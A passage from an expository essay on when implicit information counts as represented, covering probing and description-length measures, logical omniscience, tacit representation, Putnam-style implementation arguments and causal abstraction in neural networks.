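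Voita and Titov compared real grammatical labels, such as noun and verb, with a control task in which each word had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. They used the lowest layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The decoder was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But with the first code, sending the random labels took 267 kilobits, while sending the real ones took 163. Sending either set uncompressed would have taken about 5,100 kilobits.

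The decoder had to memorise the random labels word by word, which takes many weights. When the training method removed unneeded units, the decoder for real labels kept 33 and 49 units in its two hidden layers, while the decoder for random labels kept 214 and 137. Accuracy gave the wrong order in eight of ten decoder settings, and description length gave the right one in all ten. Researchers still use the method, as in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

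Voita and Titov still had to choose a type of decoder and a way to encode or train it. Their two codes gave similar results, but they note that earlier work on images found the first code far less efficient than the online one. The total also depends on how many labels Alice has to send, which can change the ranking.

### Counting training examples

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) show this in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* with a longer version of the exclusive-or. The input is a string of d random bits, and the answer is whether a fixed hidden subset of them contains an odd number of ones. One representation is the full string, and the other is the answer, but wrong 10% of the time.

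The noisy answer is 90% accurate from the start and does not improve with more examples. The string is useless at first, but each example gives an equation about which bits belong to the subset, and a reader can identify the subset exactly by solving d independent equations. With d = 20, thirty random examples are enough more than 99.9% of the time. The noisy answer therefore looks better than the string with five examples but worse with fifty.

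The information is easy to recover from the string only if the reader can solve equations. If the subset has at least two bits, a reader limited to weighted sums fails no matter how many examples it gets, for the same reason as with the two coins.

Whitney and colleagues ask the user to choose a target loss, ε. Their simpler measure is the number of examples a decoder needs to reach it. The other, *surplus description length*, adds up how far the loss is above ε at each number of training examples until it reaches the target:

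SDL = sum over n of max(0, L(n) − ε)

L(n) is the average loss after training on n examples. Once a decoder has reached the target, further data doesn't change either measure. If there aren't enough examples to reach it, researchers can report only a lower limit.

The comparison covers three representations of handwritten digits: the last hidden layer of a network trained on photographs, the raw pixels, and the output of a network trained to compress the digits. Lower numbers are better throughout.

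| Measure | Photograph network | Raw pixels | Compression network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after 60 examples | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| Loss after 31,936 examples | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Description length with 31,936 examples | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 | 3,395 | 31,936 | More than 31,936 |

The compression network looks best after 60 examples and worst after 31,936. With the larger dataset, the pixels have a lower loss than the compression network but a longer description length. This is because description length adds up the losses from the whole of training, including the early part, when the compression network had the lower loss.

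The right measure depends on what the researcher needs to know. Whitney and colleagues accept that someone who will only have 60 labelled digits should use the loss at 60. A measure based on a target loss makes more sense for someone who can buy more labels and knows how accurate the system must be. Both measures still depend on the decoder and how the researcher trains it.

### Comparing two representations directly

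Usable information can also measure how easily a decoder can turn one representation into another. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) use a decoder from a chosen family to predict one network's activations from another's, and calculate the share of variance it explains. They repeat this in the other direction and keep the lower of the two scores.

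The binary numerals from 0 to 63 show why both directions matter. A weighted sum of the six digits gives the number exactly, so a linear reader of the digits explains all of the variance in the number. A linear reader of the number predicts the first digit fairly well, because large numbers start with 1, but it predicts almost nothing about the last digit, which alternates between 0 and 1. Over all six digits, it explains exactly one-sixth of the variance. The digits and the number are informationally equivalent in Simon's sense, but their similarity for a linear reader is only one-sixth.

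A more capable reader can only raise the score. Almudévar and Ortega checked this in 12,459 comparisons between layers from 58 trained image networks. In every comparison, a reader that could only rotate the activations scored lowest, one that could also rescale them scored higher, and one that could use any weighted sums scored highest. The same two layers can therefore score as different with one reader and as nearly identical with another.

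They also connected pairs of networks with a *stitcher*, a small trained map that takes activations from a layer of one network and feeds them into the later layers of the other. If the second network still classifies images as well as before, the first network's layer contains the information needed for the task in a form the stitcher can convert. Stitching often worked much better in one direction than in the other, so success in one direction doesn't show that two layers are equivalent.

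CKA and RSA are among several standard similarity scores that don't specify a reader. They compare which inputs each network treats as alike. Almudévar and Ortega found that these scores closely track their own measure when the reader may only rotate and rescale, with R² values of 0.94 and 0.91. A researcher who uses CKA therefore in effect assumes a reader limited to those operations. This evidence comes from comparing fully connected image networks with one another, and the study didn't include transformers, which current language models use.

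## When implicit information counts as not represented

Kirsh wrote in 2003 that a system need not represent implicit knowledge in any form if recovering it takes a "prohibitive" amount of computation. What counts as prohibitive depends on the reader and the task, so applying the claim requires choosing a cutoff.

The axioms of arithmetic show how much computation it can take to recover the consequences of a belief. The axioms are rules about zero, adding one, addition, multiplication and proof by induction, and they determine every theorem that can be proved from them. Nobody who accepts the axioms knows all these theorems. A program could in principle find them all by listing every possible proof in order of length, but there is no general way to calculate how long it would take to reach a given theorem. If there were, a program could run for that long and find out whether any given statement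 is provable. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this.

Kurt Gödel's methods provide an extreme example. Logicians can construct an arithmetic statement that is true exactly when it has no proof from the axioms of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. If it had such a proof, it would be false, so if the axioms prove only truths, it has no such proof and is therefore true. It is also a theorem, because a program could prove it by checking every shorter candidate proof. But any proof from the axioms needs at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A reader who also assumes that the axioms prove only truths can show that the statement is true in a few lines, using the argument above.

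### Knowing every consequence at once

The standard formal model of knowledge leaves out the computation needed to recover implicit information. In this model, which the logician Jaakko Hintikka introduced in 1962, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every possible world compatible with the agent's information.

A sudoku is a 9-by-9 grid with some of the digits filled in. The solver has to complete it so that every row, column and 3-by-3 block contains each digit from 1 to 9. About 6.7 × 10²¹ completed grids satisfy these rules, but a properly made puzzle has exactly one that also fits the printed digits. According to Hintikka's model, anyone who has read the rules and the printed digits already knows the whole solution, because together they rule out every other grid.

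The same is true of every other consequence. If A implies B, then B is true in every world where A is true, so an agent who knows A also knows B. Every agent also knows all the truths of logic, since these hold in every world. Hintikka called this the problem of *logical omniscience*.

In *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994), Halpern, Moses and Vardi point out that omniscience is harmless for many purposes, because the designer of a system ascribes the knowledge to it and nobody assumes that the system computes it. For example, suppose one computer sends a message to another, which replies only if the message arrives. The designer, who only wants to know what the reply guarantees, can say that the first computer knows its message arrived once it gets the reply, even if it runs no program that draws this conclusion.

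The difference between explicit and implicit information matters if an agent has to act on the implicit information. Robert Stalnaker argued in 1991 that it makes no sense to describe an agent as computing if it already knows every consequence of what it knows. A logic of knowledge that assumes such omniscience as a harmless simplification therefore leaves out reasoning, which it might have helped to explain.

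### Where the responses draw the line

Hintikka mentioned that "knows" in his model could be read as "has information from which it follows", though he did not favour this reading. *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque, 1984) took it up. In Levesque's logic, an agent implicitly believes everything that follows from what it believes, and explicitly believes a much smaller set.

Levesque defined the smaller set by replacing possible worlds with *situations*. A possible world makes every statement either true or false, whereas a situation can leave a statement undecided or support both the statement and its denial. An agent explicitly believes a statement if every situation compatible with its beliefs supports that statement.

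Suppose the sudoku has a 5 printed in its top left corner. The rules imply that either the corner isn't 5 or the cell next to it isn't 5. Any solver would conclude that the next cell isn't 5. In Levesque's logic this conclusion is not an explicit belief, because some situations support both "the corner is 5" and "the corner isn't 5". Such a situation supports the printed digit and the rule, but it need not support anything about the next cell.

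Explicit beliefs can be quick to check. Suppose the agent's beliefs are a list of "or" statements, and the question is another "or" statement. A program only has to look for a belief whose alternatives all appear in the question. The number of comparisons grows at most in proportion to the length of the list times the length of the question. If the beliefs and questions can have any form, no quick method is known, so here too the amount of computation depends on how the information is written.

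Levesque's cutoff doesn't match what people find easy. It excludes the one-step conclusion about the next cell, which a child could draw. But it includes "the corner is 5 or the moon is hollow" among the agent's explicit beliefs, because the agent believes that the corner is 5, and it would still include that sentence with a thousand more alternatives added. The cutoff depends on which logical steps the agent is allowed, not on the memory, practice and attention that affect how much effort a person needs.

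In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985), Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed another restriction: roughly, an agent must be aware of a concept to have beliefs about it. This explains why someone who has never heard of prime numbers has no beliefs about them. It doesn't help with the sudoku, because a beginner understands "the last cell is 7" before knowing whether it is true. The restriction could exclude that statement only if being aware of it meant having worked it out, and it would then still need a limit on how much an agent can work out.

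Halpern, Moses and Vardi include the computation needed to recover information in their model of knowledge. Each agent has an algorithm that takes the agent's own data and a question, and returns "yes", "no" or "don't know". The agent explicitly knows a fact if its algorithm returns "yes" when asked whether the fact is true.

One sudoku algorithm looks for any cell where the row, column and block leave only one possible digit, fills it in, and repeats until it gets stuck. It solves easy puzzles, but on harder ones it returns "don't know" for most of the cells. Another algorithm also guesses, and tries a different digit whenever a guess leads to a contradiction, so it solves every puzzle. Two agents who see the same digits have the same implicit knowledge, but their explicit knowledge depends on which algorithm they use. A designer can also add a time limit, so that the cutoff for explicit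 knowledge depends on how much time a particular reader has.

This model is very close to Kirsh's measure, and it is too lenient in much the same way that constant time was because of lookup tables. Suppose an agent's algorithm answers "yes" to one unproved conjecture and "don't know" to everything else. If the conjecture happens to be true, the agent counts as knowing it. Requiring the algorithm never to give a wrong answer doesn't help, because its only "yes" is correct. It helps more to test the algorithm on many questions of the same type, as measures of usable information do.

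*Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern and Pucella, 2005) extended the model to algorithms that make random choices and sometimes give wrong answers, and treated each answer as evidence. For example, one common test for prime numbers always returns "prime" for an odd prime, but also returns it up to a quarter of the time for an odd composite number. If the number is composite, the chance of ten wrong answers in a row is less than one in a million. For such algorithms, a cutoff has to specify how much error is acceptable as well as how much computation.

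### Available for one purpose but not another

Stalnaker also questioned whether storing a sentence makes its content available. An agent may need a long search to find a sentence it has stored, yet immediately see an easy consequence that it never stored. For example, a person knows that 40,003 is larger than 12 without having a memory of that fact. Whether information is stored or derived therefore doesn't determine whether it is available.

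The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo argue that, to predict what someone will do, we need to specify what information is available to them *for which purposes*. In one of their examples, someone struggles to think of an English word that ends in "mt" but immediately says yes when asked whether "dreamt" is one.

The person's knowledge of English contains the answer to both questions, but it is much easier to get from a word to its last letters than from the last letters to a word. Likewise, looking up "dreamt" in a dictionary takes a moment, but finding every word that ends in "mt" requires reading the whole book.

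Elga and Rayo would describe such a person with a table of the information available under each condition, rather than a single list of what the person knows. This gives many cutoffs instead of one. It also allows for reasoning, since attending to one question may make information available for the next. But such a table can fit almost any behaviour unless a theory also specifies which entries should change together. Elga and Rayo therefore require obvious logical consequences to become available as an agent's attention shifts, which again raises the question of what counts as obvious.

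### Rules that nobody stored

People can often work out the consequences of their beliefs if they have time to think. But psychologists also call some information implicit that people can't recover however long they think. For example, English speakers follow rules of grammar that they can't state, and those who never studied grammar may lack the concepts that linguists use to state them, such as "adjectival phrase". Kirsh thought it odd to call both these rules and the consequences of people's beliefs "implicit knowledge".

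The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in a 1982 essay that Spitzer (2016) discusses in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, defined information as *implicitly* represented if it follows logically from what is explicitly represented. A system that explicitly represents "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if it has never derived this. Because the definition doesn't limit the length of the deduction, anyone who explicitly represents the axioms of arithmetic also implicitly represents a theorem that takes 10¹⁰⁰ symbols to prove. Kirsh's claim would let us reject this type of result.

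Dennett's third category is *tacit* representation, and his example is a pocket calculator. It computes that 2 + 2 = 4 without looking up a stored sum or rule. Engineers designed its circuits so that its answers would follow the rules of arithmetic. Spitzer describes a tacit representation as the structure that gives a system some ability, and notes that the system does not use this structure as a representation.

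The calculator can produce any sum that fits on its display almost immediately, so the sums are nearly explicit for anyone who can press the keys. Its answers never depend on the order of the numbers in an addition, but it cannot produce the general law that a + b = b + a or use it to work out anything else. A person could work out the law from the circuit diagram, but for the calculator it is *built-in information*, a fact that a process relies on without storing a statement of it.

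Spitzer argues that tacit representations are genuine representations. She uses Fred Dretske's account, in which a state represents something if it carries information about it and has the function of doing so. The calculator's circuits carry information about how to do arithmetic, and engineers designed them for that purpose. Spitzer makes the same argument about crickets. A female cricket finds a male by his song. Her hearing tube is tuned to the song of her species, and each burst of song turns her towards the male and sets her moving. She doesn't seem to identify the song, work out its source and plan a route. Andy Clark concluded that she needs nothing worth calling an internal representation, but Spitzer thinks the cricket's body tacitly represents how to find a mate, because natural selection shaped it for that purpose.

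Spitzer admits that her everyday sense of "information" is vague, and it may make her argument cover too much. By her argument, a rubber band might tacitly represent how to stretch, because manufacturers design it to. Yet Cummins used rubber bands as a clear example of things that follow a rule without representing it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks considered calling his robots' inner states implicit representations, but declined because they differed from ordinary representations in too many ways. Here, a representation has to be something that a system can use to get information, so the calculator's circuits represent arithmetic for an engineer who studies them but not for the calculator.

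### Information in the order of steps and in the surroundings

Cummins calls information *inexplicit* if a system has it without any symbol that expresses it. One of his examples is a program that looks for faults in electrical circuits and checks the capacitors only after verifying that the power supply works. When the program reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, the system has the information that the power supply works, even if it has no record of this in memory, because the program could not have reached that instruction otherwise. Cummins calls this information *control-implicit* because it is implicit in which step the program has reached.

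The next instruction can rely on this information without any extra computation. But if another part of the system needs to report on the power supply, it has no stored value to read. Making the information explicit takes just one extra instruction that writes "power supply working" to memory, but only someone who can change the program can add it. Information left implicit is also fragile. If a programmer later adds a shortcut straight to the capacitor check, the later steps will still rely on the power supply working, and no stored statement will contradict them.

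Cummins also imagines giving someone directions to his house, such as "Two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon." The directions specify where he lives, but a person can't work out the location just by thinking about them. Someone with two sets of directions would have to follow both, or trace them on a detailed map, to tell whether they lead to the same house. Cummins calls this kind of information *domain-implicit*, because it is partly in the surroundings.

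Someone who has only the directions lacks information needed to find the location, just as an eavesdropper may lack a key. More time would not help, so it would be misleading to call the location too hard to compute. Someone with a map can compute it, and someone at the starting house can find it by walking. The directions also depend on facts that they don't mention. They work if the traveller leaves after seven, when the neighbours have usually parked in front of their homes, but on another day they may lead to the bus depot.

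### Assumptions about a rigid world

In Marr's theory, vision depends on the world in a similar way. When an object moves, the visual system has to work out the object's three-dimensional shape from a series of flat images. The images alone don't determine the shape, because the object's parts could be moving towards or away from the viewer in any number of ways. Marr proposed that the system assumes objects are rigid, meaning that the distance between any two points on an object stays the same.

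Suppose the visual system has three images of four points on a rigid object, seen from far enough away that differences in depth don't affect apparent size. In each image, it must find the depth of three points relative to the fourth, so there are nine unknown depths. The four points form six pairs, and because the object is rigid, the actual distance between the points in each pair is the same in all three images. This gives two equations for each pair, or twelve in total. Shimon Ullman proved in the 1970s that these images determine the object's shape if the points don't lie in one plane and the three views are distinct, although the system can't distinguish the shape from its mirror image in depth.

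An algorithm that solves these equations need not contain a statement that objects are rigid, because that assumption is built into the choice of equations. Kirsh suggested that such assumptions might be better understood as conditions for the algorithm's success than as things the visual system knows. The algorithm gets the right shape if the object is rigid, but otherwise it may never finish, or the person may see an illusion. For instance, dots on a flat screen can move so that people see a rigid, rotating cylinder, even though the distances between the dots keep changing.

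Suppose a different system first tests whether an object is rigid, stores the result, and uses another method for non-rigid materials such as jelly and cloth. This system represents whether the object is rigid, because other processes can read the stored result, and the result can be wrong about a particular object and be corrected. The first algorithm applies the same equations to everything and has no state that could indicate that an object isn't rigid, which is a good reason to prefer Kirsh's description of it.

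Kirsh also raised a difficulty for this description. Noam Chomsky held that people are born with a universal grammar that causes them to learn languages in certain ways. If an inborn constraint on grammar can be knowledge that has effects, it isn't obvious why an inborn constraint on vision can't be. But a constraint may affect what a system does even if nothing in the system can read it, as with the calculator's circuits. For both grammar and vision, we would need to know whether some process can extract and use the constraint, and its effects on behaviour don't settle that.

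### Three possible cutoffs

Implicit information could count as not represented when the system has no way to use it. Another possible cutoff is when no polynomial-time method can recover it, meaning a method whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A third is when a particular reader can't recover it with the computation available for a particular task.

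| Information and reader | Any route to use? | Polynomial-time method? | Within the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last missing digit in a sudoku row, for a person with one minute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Solution of a hard 9-by-9 sudoku, for a person with one minute | Yes, with more time | Yes, but only because the size is fixed | No |
| Solution of a hard 9-by-9 sudoku, for a fast program with one minute | Yes | Yes, but only because the size is fixed | Yes |
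| Rigidity assumption, for Marr's visual algorithm | No | No | No |

The polynomial-time cutoff doesn't depend on the speed of the computer. A machine that is a thousand times faster can solve larger problems, but the number of steps still grows with problem size in the same way. This makes the cutoff useful for comparing general methods. However, it is informative only for problems whose size can grow. There are finitely many 9-by-9 sudokus and finitely many chess positions, so both problems pass automatically. No polynomial-time method is known for sudokus of every size, and finding one would also give polynomial-time methods for thousands of other hard problems.

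Polynomial time can also be far too long in practice. If a method takes n¹⁰ steps, a problem of size 1,000 takes 10³⁰ steps, and a computer that performs a billion steps per second would need about 30 trillion years to finish. But a method whose steps double with each added item takes only about a million steps for twenty items. A system that has to act soon must solve a problem of a particular size, so the growth rate is a poor guide to what information the system can use.

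A budget avoids these problems but makes the cutoff depend on the task. If the person with the hard sudoku gets an hour instead of a minute, they may solve it within the budget, although nothing on the page or in their head has changed. It is natural to say that the extra time made the solution available to them for this task, but strange to say that it made them represent the solution.

Even if information counts as represented whenever the reader has any route to it, there is still a time limit, because the reader must be able to complete the route with the time and memory it could ever have. This limit is very loose, but without it, a person who accepts the axioms of arithmetic would represent the theorem with the 10¹⁰⁰-symbol proof, since they could in principle check every shorter candidate, even though no person could ever finish.

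This suggests a limited version of Kirsh's claim. If recovering some information would take more computation than a reader could ever perform, the reader has no practical way to use that information, and there is little reason to say that the reader represents it. If the reader could recover the information, but not within the limits of a particular task, it is better to call the information implicit and state how much computation recovery takes. For built-in assumptions such as rigidity, no computational limit needs to be specified, because the process has no way to extract them.

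The line is still partly arbitrary, because there is no exact limit to the number of steps a person can complete in a lifetime, and some people would manage more than others. Vague limits are common, though, and this one leaves many cases clear. Anyone can easily find the last digit in a row, but no one could come close to finishing the 10¹⁰⁰-symbol proof. For cases in between, researchers can report the reader, the method and the amount of computation required, and leave open whether the information counts as represented.

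### Costly information that still matters

Cummins gives a strong reason not to ignore information just because a system doesn't represent it. He argues that the basic explanations in cognitive science appeal to the rules a system executes, and that a system's representations can affect its behaviour only because it executes rules. A theorist who listed only the contents of the circuit-checking program's memory would miss why its later steps can safely depend on the power supply working.

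Information that takes too much computation to recover can also explain what happens to a system. Suppose a sudoku solver guesses that a cell is 7 and runs into a contradiction twenty moves later. The printed digits determined from the start that the cell was 3, which explains why the guess failed. The solver may have been unable to work this out in the time available. But the explanation still holds if we say that the solver did not represent the 3, because it requires only that the printed digits rule out a 7.

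Information that takes too much computation to recover now may be recoverable later by a faster reader. In 1977, *Scientific American* printed an encrypted message that the cipher's inventors thought would be safe for an enormous time, and a team decoded the same message in 1994. A claim that information takes too much computation to recover should therefore specify both a reader and a date, unless someone has proved that no method could do better.

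The limit on how much computation may be used to recover information should be strict for someone who relies on that information, such as a driver who has to brake at a red light. It should be generous for someone who wants to keep information from others, because they may have better methods, faster machines and more patience. If a trained network no longer answers a dangerous question, the answer may count as not represented for ordinary users but still count as represented for an attacker who has a week to recover it.

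## When the decoder supplies the answer itself

A generous limit on the decoder suits someone guarding a secret. But a powerful enough decoder can work out the answer on its own, or contain it from the start, and its user may then wrongly credit the representation. With no limit, a user can treat almost anything as a representation of almost anything else.

Philosophers came to this problem by asking what it takes for a physical object to run a particular program. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object implements every *finite-state automaton*, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state comes next. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) goes through the argument using Putnam's example of an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B.

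Outside influences such as radiation keep changing a rock slightly, so its exact physical condition is never the same twice. Its conditions during the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 can be labelled s₁ to s₇, in order. If A means "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B means "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does. Other definitions would match the same rock to any other automaton. The rock only has to keep changing, because the person who writes the definitions works out the automaton's sequence and puts it into them.

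In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him. Some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same structure as the word processor WordStar, so by the standard definition of computation the wall is running WordStar. A big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs. Searle concluded that computation is not a physical property of objects, because it depends on an observer who treats some of their states as 0s and 1s. He thought a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall, but that computation would still depend on the observer.

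### Getting the unrealised transitions right

Chalmers replied that a real implementation must also behave correctly in situations that never arise. If state C leads to state D in the automaton, the object must be one that would go into D if it were in C. Putnam's definitions don't specify any condition of the rock for states that the automaton didn't reach during those seven minutes, so the rock matches a record of one run but not the automaton's rules. Even the transitions that did happen are unreliable, since a gust of wind at 12:03 might have put the rock into a condition with no label.

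This requirement excludes ordinary rocks, but Chalmers shows that an object can meet it with just a clock, which goes through the same sequence whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays where someone sets it. With the dial at 1, successive clock positions stand for the states that the automaton goes through from its usual starting state. If this leaves out a state, the first clock position with the dial at 2 stands for that state, and the mapping continues from there. Every state then leads reliably to the right next state, so any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2025 review of such objections, explains that this result depends on the freedom to define states arbitrarily.

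Automata that take input are harder to imitate, because their next state depends on the input they receive. But an object that records all its inputs is in a different condition after every possible series of inputs, so someone can label each condition with the state the automaton would have reached. Chalmers accepts an odd consequence of this. If a machine tests whether a number is prime but prints 0 whatever the result, then a machine that simply prints 0 also implements this prime tester, provided it has a dial and a list of its inputs.

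His solution is to describe minds and computers with automata whose states have several parts. Each part must occupy its own region of the object and change correctly for every combination of the parts' states. For an object to imitate such an automaton by labelling alone, each of its parts would need to contain a record of what all the parts were doing before. With three parts, the object would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large.

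No object could grow like that for long, so limited resources rule out these imitations in practice. Chalmers wanted a better reason, because such an object is still logically possible and seems to have the wrong causal structure. He suggested requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but left the details open.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argued for a weaker claim than Putnam's: over a finite period, every object open to outside influences implements the series of states an automaton goes through as it runs a program. This matters for theories of consciousness, since it is hard to see how a person's experience could depend on transitions that never happen. But a reader who wants information from a representation needs more than a record of one run, unless they already know which question will come up.

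### Comparing the work with and without the representation

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, answers the argument by counting the work of translation. In his version, a waterfall can start in any of n states, and each leads to a different final state. We number the starting states from 1 to n and choose any rule that pairs each number with a different number from 1 to n. We then label each final state with the number the rule gives for its starting state. The waterfall now appears to compute the rule, which could encode chess moves.

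To use the waterfall for chess, a player would have to translate the board position into a starting state of the waterfall, then translate the final state into a good move. Aaronson thinks any program able to do this would almost certainly be solving the chess problem itself. He conjectures that for every chess program that consults the waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't consult it and needs about as much time and memory. Nobody has proved this, but if he is right, the waterfall contributes nothing to the chess, whoever is observing it.

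The argument suggests a test that applies to any representation. Compare the work of doing a task with the representation and without it:

saving = work without it − (work to encode the question + work to decode the answer)

Suppose a dial has 100 positions, numbered 00 to 99, and each press of a button moves it forward one position. Its owner says it multiplies digits. To multiply 7 by 8, the owner sets the dial to 78, presses the button, and looks up the new position, 79, in a table, where the entry is 56. The table has an entry for every position, so the answer is right for every pair of digits, even pairs nobody has tried.

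Without the dial, the owner could move every entry in the table back one place and look up 78 directly. The table would still have 100 entries and the owner would still need one lookup, but would no longer have to set the dial and press the button. The dial therefore adds work, and it does none of the multiplication, which was all done when somebody filled in the table.

The test works only if we count the size of the table, or the work of filling it in, as well as the lookup. Otherwise every finite task would take a single step. We must also count the work of encoding, because if the owner set the dial to 55 so that it would move to 56, they would have to do the multiplication before pressing the button. Aaronson makes the same point about factoring, which is trivial if the numbers are already written as products of primes.

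A slide rule, by contrast, saves work. The user lines up two numbered scales, reads a number off one of them and places the decimal point. For numbers of up to three digits, the dial's owner would need a table with a million entries, while the slide rule's user would do about as much work as for smaller numbers, though the answer would be accurate to only about three figures.

The reader also has to be answering the same question in both cases we compare. Someone who finds the dial at 79, and knows how the owner uses it, can tell that the digits were 7 and 8. The dial therefore provides information that the table alone doesn't. To find out whether the dial also does any multiplication, we have to compare reading it with being told the two digits.

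Computer scientists face a similar difficulty when they compare how hard problems are. They can show that a problem is as hard as any in its class by showing that a program with instant answers to it could solve all the others. But if the program can solve the others without those answers, every problem in the class passes this test. Researchers therefore limit the program's resources so that, they believe, it can't solve the others without those answers. For problems that can be solved in polynomial time, they often allow the program very little memory. By the same reasoning, a decoder should be too weak to do the task from the original input alone.

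### Matching networks to algorithms they do not perform

*Causal abstraction* is a way to test which algorithm a neural network uses. It extends the kind of swap that turned "spider" into "ant" in Anthropic's experiment. Researchers propose an algorithm with an intermediate value and run the network on two inputs. They copy the part of the activations that supposedly holds this value from one run into the other. If the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts, they take this as evidence that the network uses the algorithm. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer.

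A network may hold the value in a pattern across many activations, so researchers apply an *alignment map*, a reversible calculation that turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers. They swap some of these numbers, reverse the map, and run the rest of the network. They usually restrict the map to a rotation, which makes each new number a weighted sum of the activations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction the method can match any algorithm for a task to any network that meets five conditions:

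- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's intermediate values in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
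- The network gives the right answer to every input.

Under these conditions, some alignment map makes the network's output match the algorithm's after every swap of values taken from other runs. The proof relies on the unlimited precision of real numbers, which lets the map encode the complete input in each number on its new list. Swapping one of these numbers usually creates a combination that no input produces. The map can translate this combination back into any unused pattern of activations, so it uses one that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. In effect, the map contains a table with the right answer for every swap, like the table that came with the dial.

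Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether they could train such maps in practice. They used Pythia, a set of language models of different sizes. In the task, a prompt introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, then describes Kristi giving something to somebody. The model should answer "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name.

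Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned this task. Yet the researchers used a flexible alignment map to match the algorithm perfectly to models of every size before training, when their weights were still random. They could also match it, less accurately, to the fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million weights, which never learned the task. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so these results show that the problem extends to networks the theorem doesn't cover.

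The results also depended on how complex the map was. With the largest model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, even though the model only began to do the task after about 3,000 steps. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy rose at roughly the same rate as the model's own.

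In a smaller experiment, networks had to judge whether two pairs of inputs were either both matching or both non-matching. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights, but no map got above about 50% for an algorithm that copies the first input and computes the answer from it. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small for this algorithm, so a map can exist in principle even if the training method doesn't find it.

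### Whether a limit on the decoder solves the problem

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the theorem as a stronger version of the older philosophical arguments. Philosophers had presumed that causal and counterfactual requirements like Chalmers's would block them. Causal abstraction includes such requirements, because researchers check what the network does after each swap, but an unrestricted map can still satisfy them.

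Testing the map on new cases helps more. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. A map that has mostly memorised answers should fail this way, while one that finds a value the network uses should work for any name. However, the test is less demanding when the two sets are similar. The same maps did well on new prompts with familiar names.

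The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, which the theorem doesn't cover. This may exclude too much, since there is evidence that networks encode some information in ways that weighted sums can't extract. It may also fail to prevent false matches. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can link unrelated features so that together they imitate the value researchers are looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations failed on tasks that needed more flexible maps, but allowing a wider range of linear maps made false matches more likely.

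Other researchers add further conditions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) requires linear maps that can't magnify any pattern of activations. This limit is precise, but the researchers still had to choose it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement after every swap doesn't show where in the network each value is. To show that, researchers must also assign each value a separate part of the network.

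Limiting the decoder therefore prevents the most extreme false matches, but researchers must still choose the limit. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case. They leaned towards linear maps because the accuracy of these maps followed the model's own performance, but they could not formally justify this preference.

The choice of limit on the decoder's computation is less arbitrary when the decoder is part of the system. For example, if a network has two layers after the one researchers are studying, the limit is what those two layers can compute.

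Researchers can also compare two representations using the same decoder, much as they check how well a probe learns random labels. The eight-layer map worked on the largest Pythia model both before and after training, so its success is weak evidence of what the model learned. A one-layer map worked only after training. Training therefore made the value easier to extract with a one-layer map, and researchers can conclude this without deciding which map is the right one.

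## Testing what a network makes explicit with limited decoders

A *probe* is a small decoder that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. A *linear probe* can use only a weighted sum of the activations, so if it predicts the property well, the property takes very little computation to recover.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the sixth layer of a language model makes explicit which words are nouns. The researcher runs several thousand sentences through the model and saves the sixth layer's activations at each word, perhaps 768 numbers per word. A linguist labels each word as a noun or not. The researcher sets some sentences aside and trains the probe on the rest, adjusting its 768 multipliers until the weighted sum is high for nouns and low for other words. The model's own weights don't change. The researcher then counts how often the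 probe is right about the words in the sentences set aside.

The probe's score on the training sentences would mean little, because a weighted sum of 768 activations can match any labels for 768 words, even random ones, as long as no word's activations are a weighted sum of the other words'. The score on new sentences has to be compared with a baseline, because if a quarter of the words are nouns, a probe that always answers "not a noun" is right 75% of the time. Researchers often compare it with the score of the same kind of probe trained on an earlier layer, or on the same layer before the network was trained. If the probe does better on the sixth layer than on the first, the layers in between have either made the information easier to extract or brought it in from neighbouring words.

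### Linear readout in the visual system

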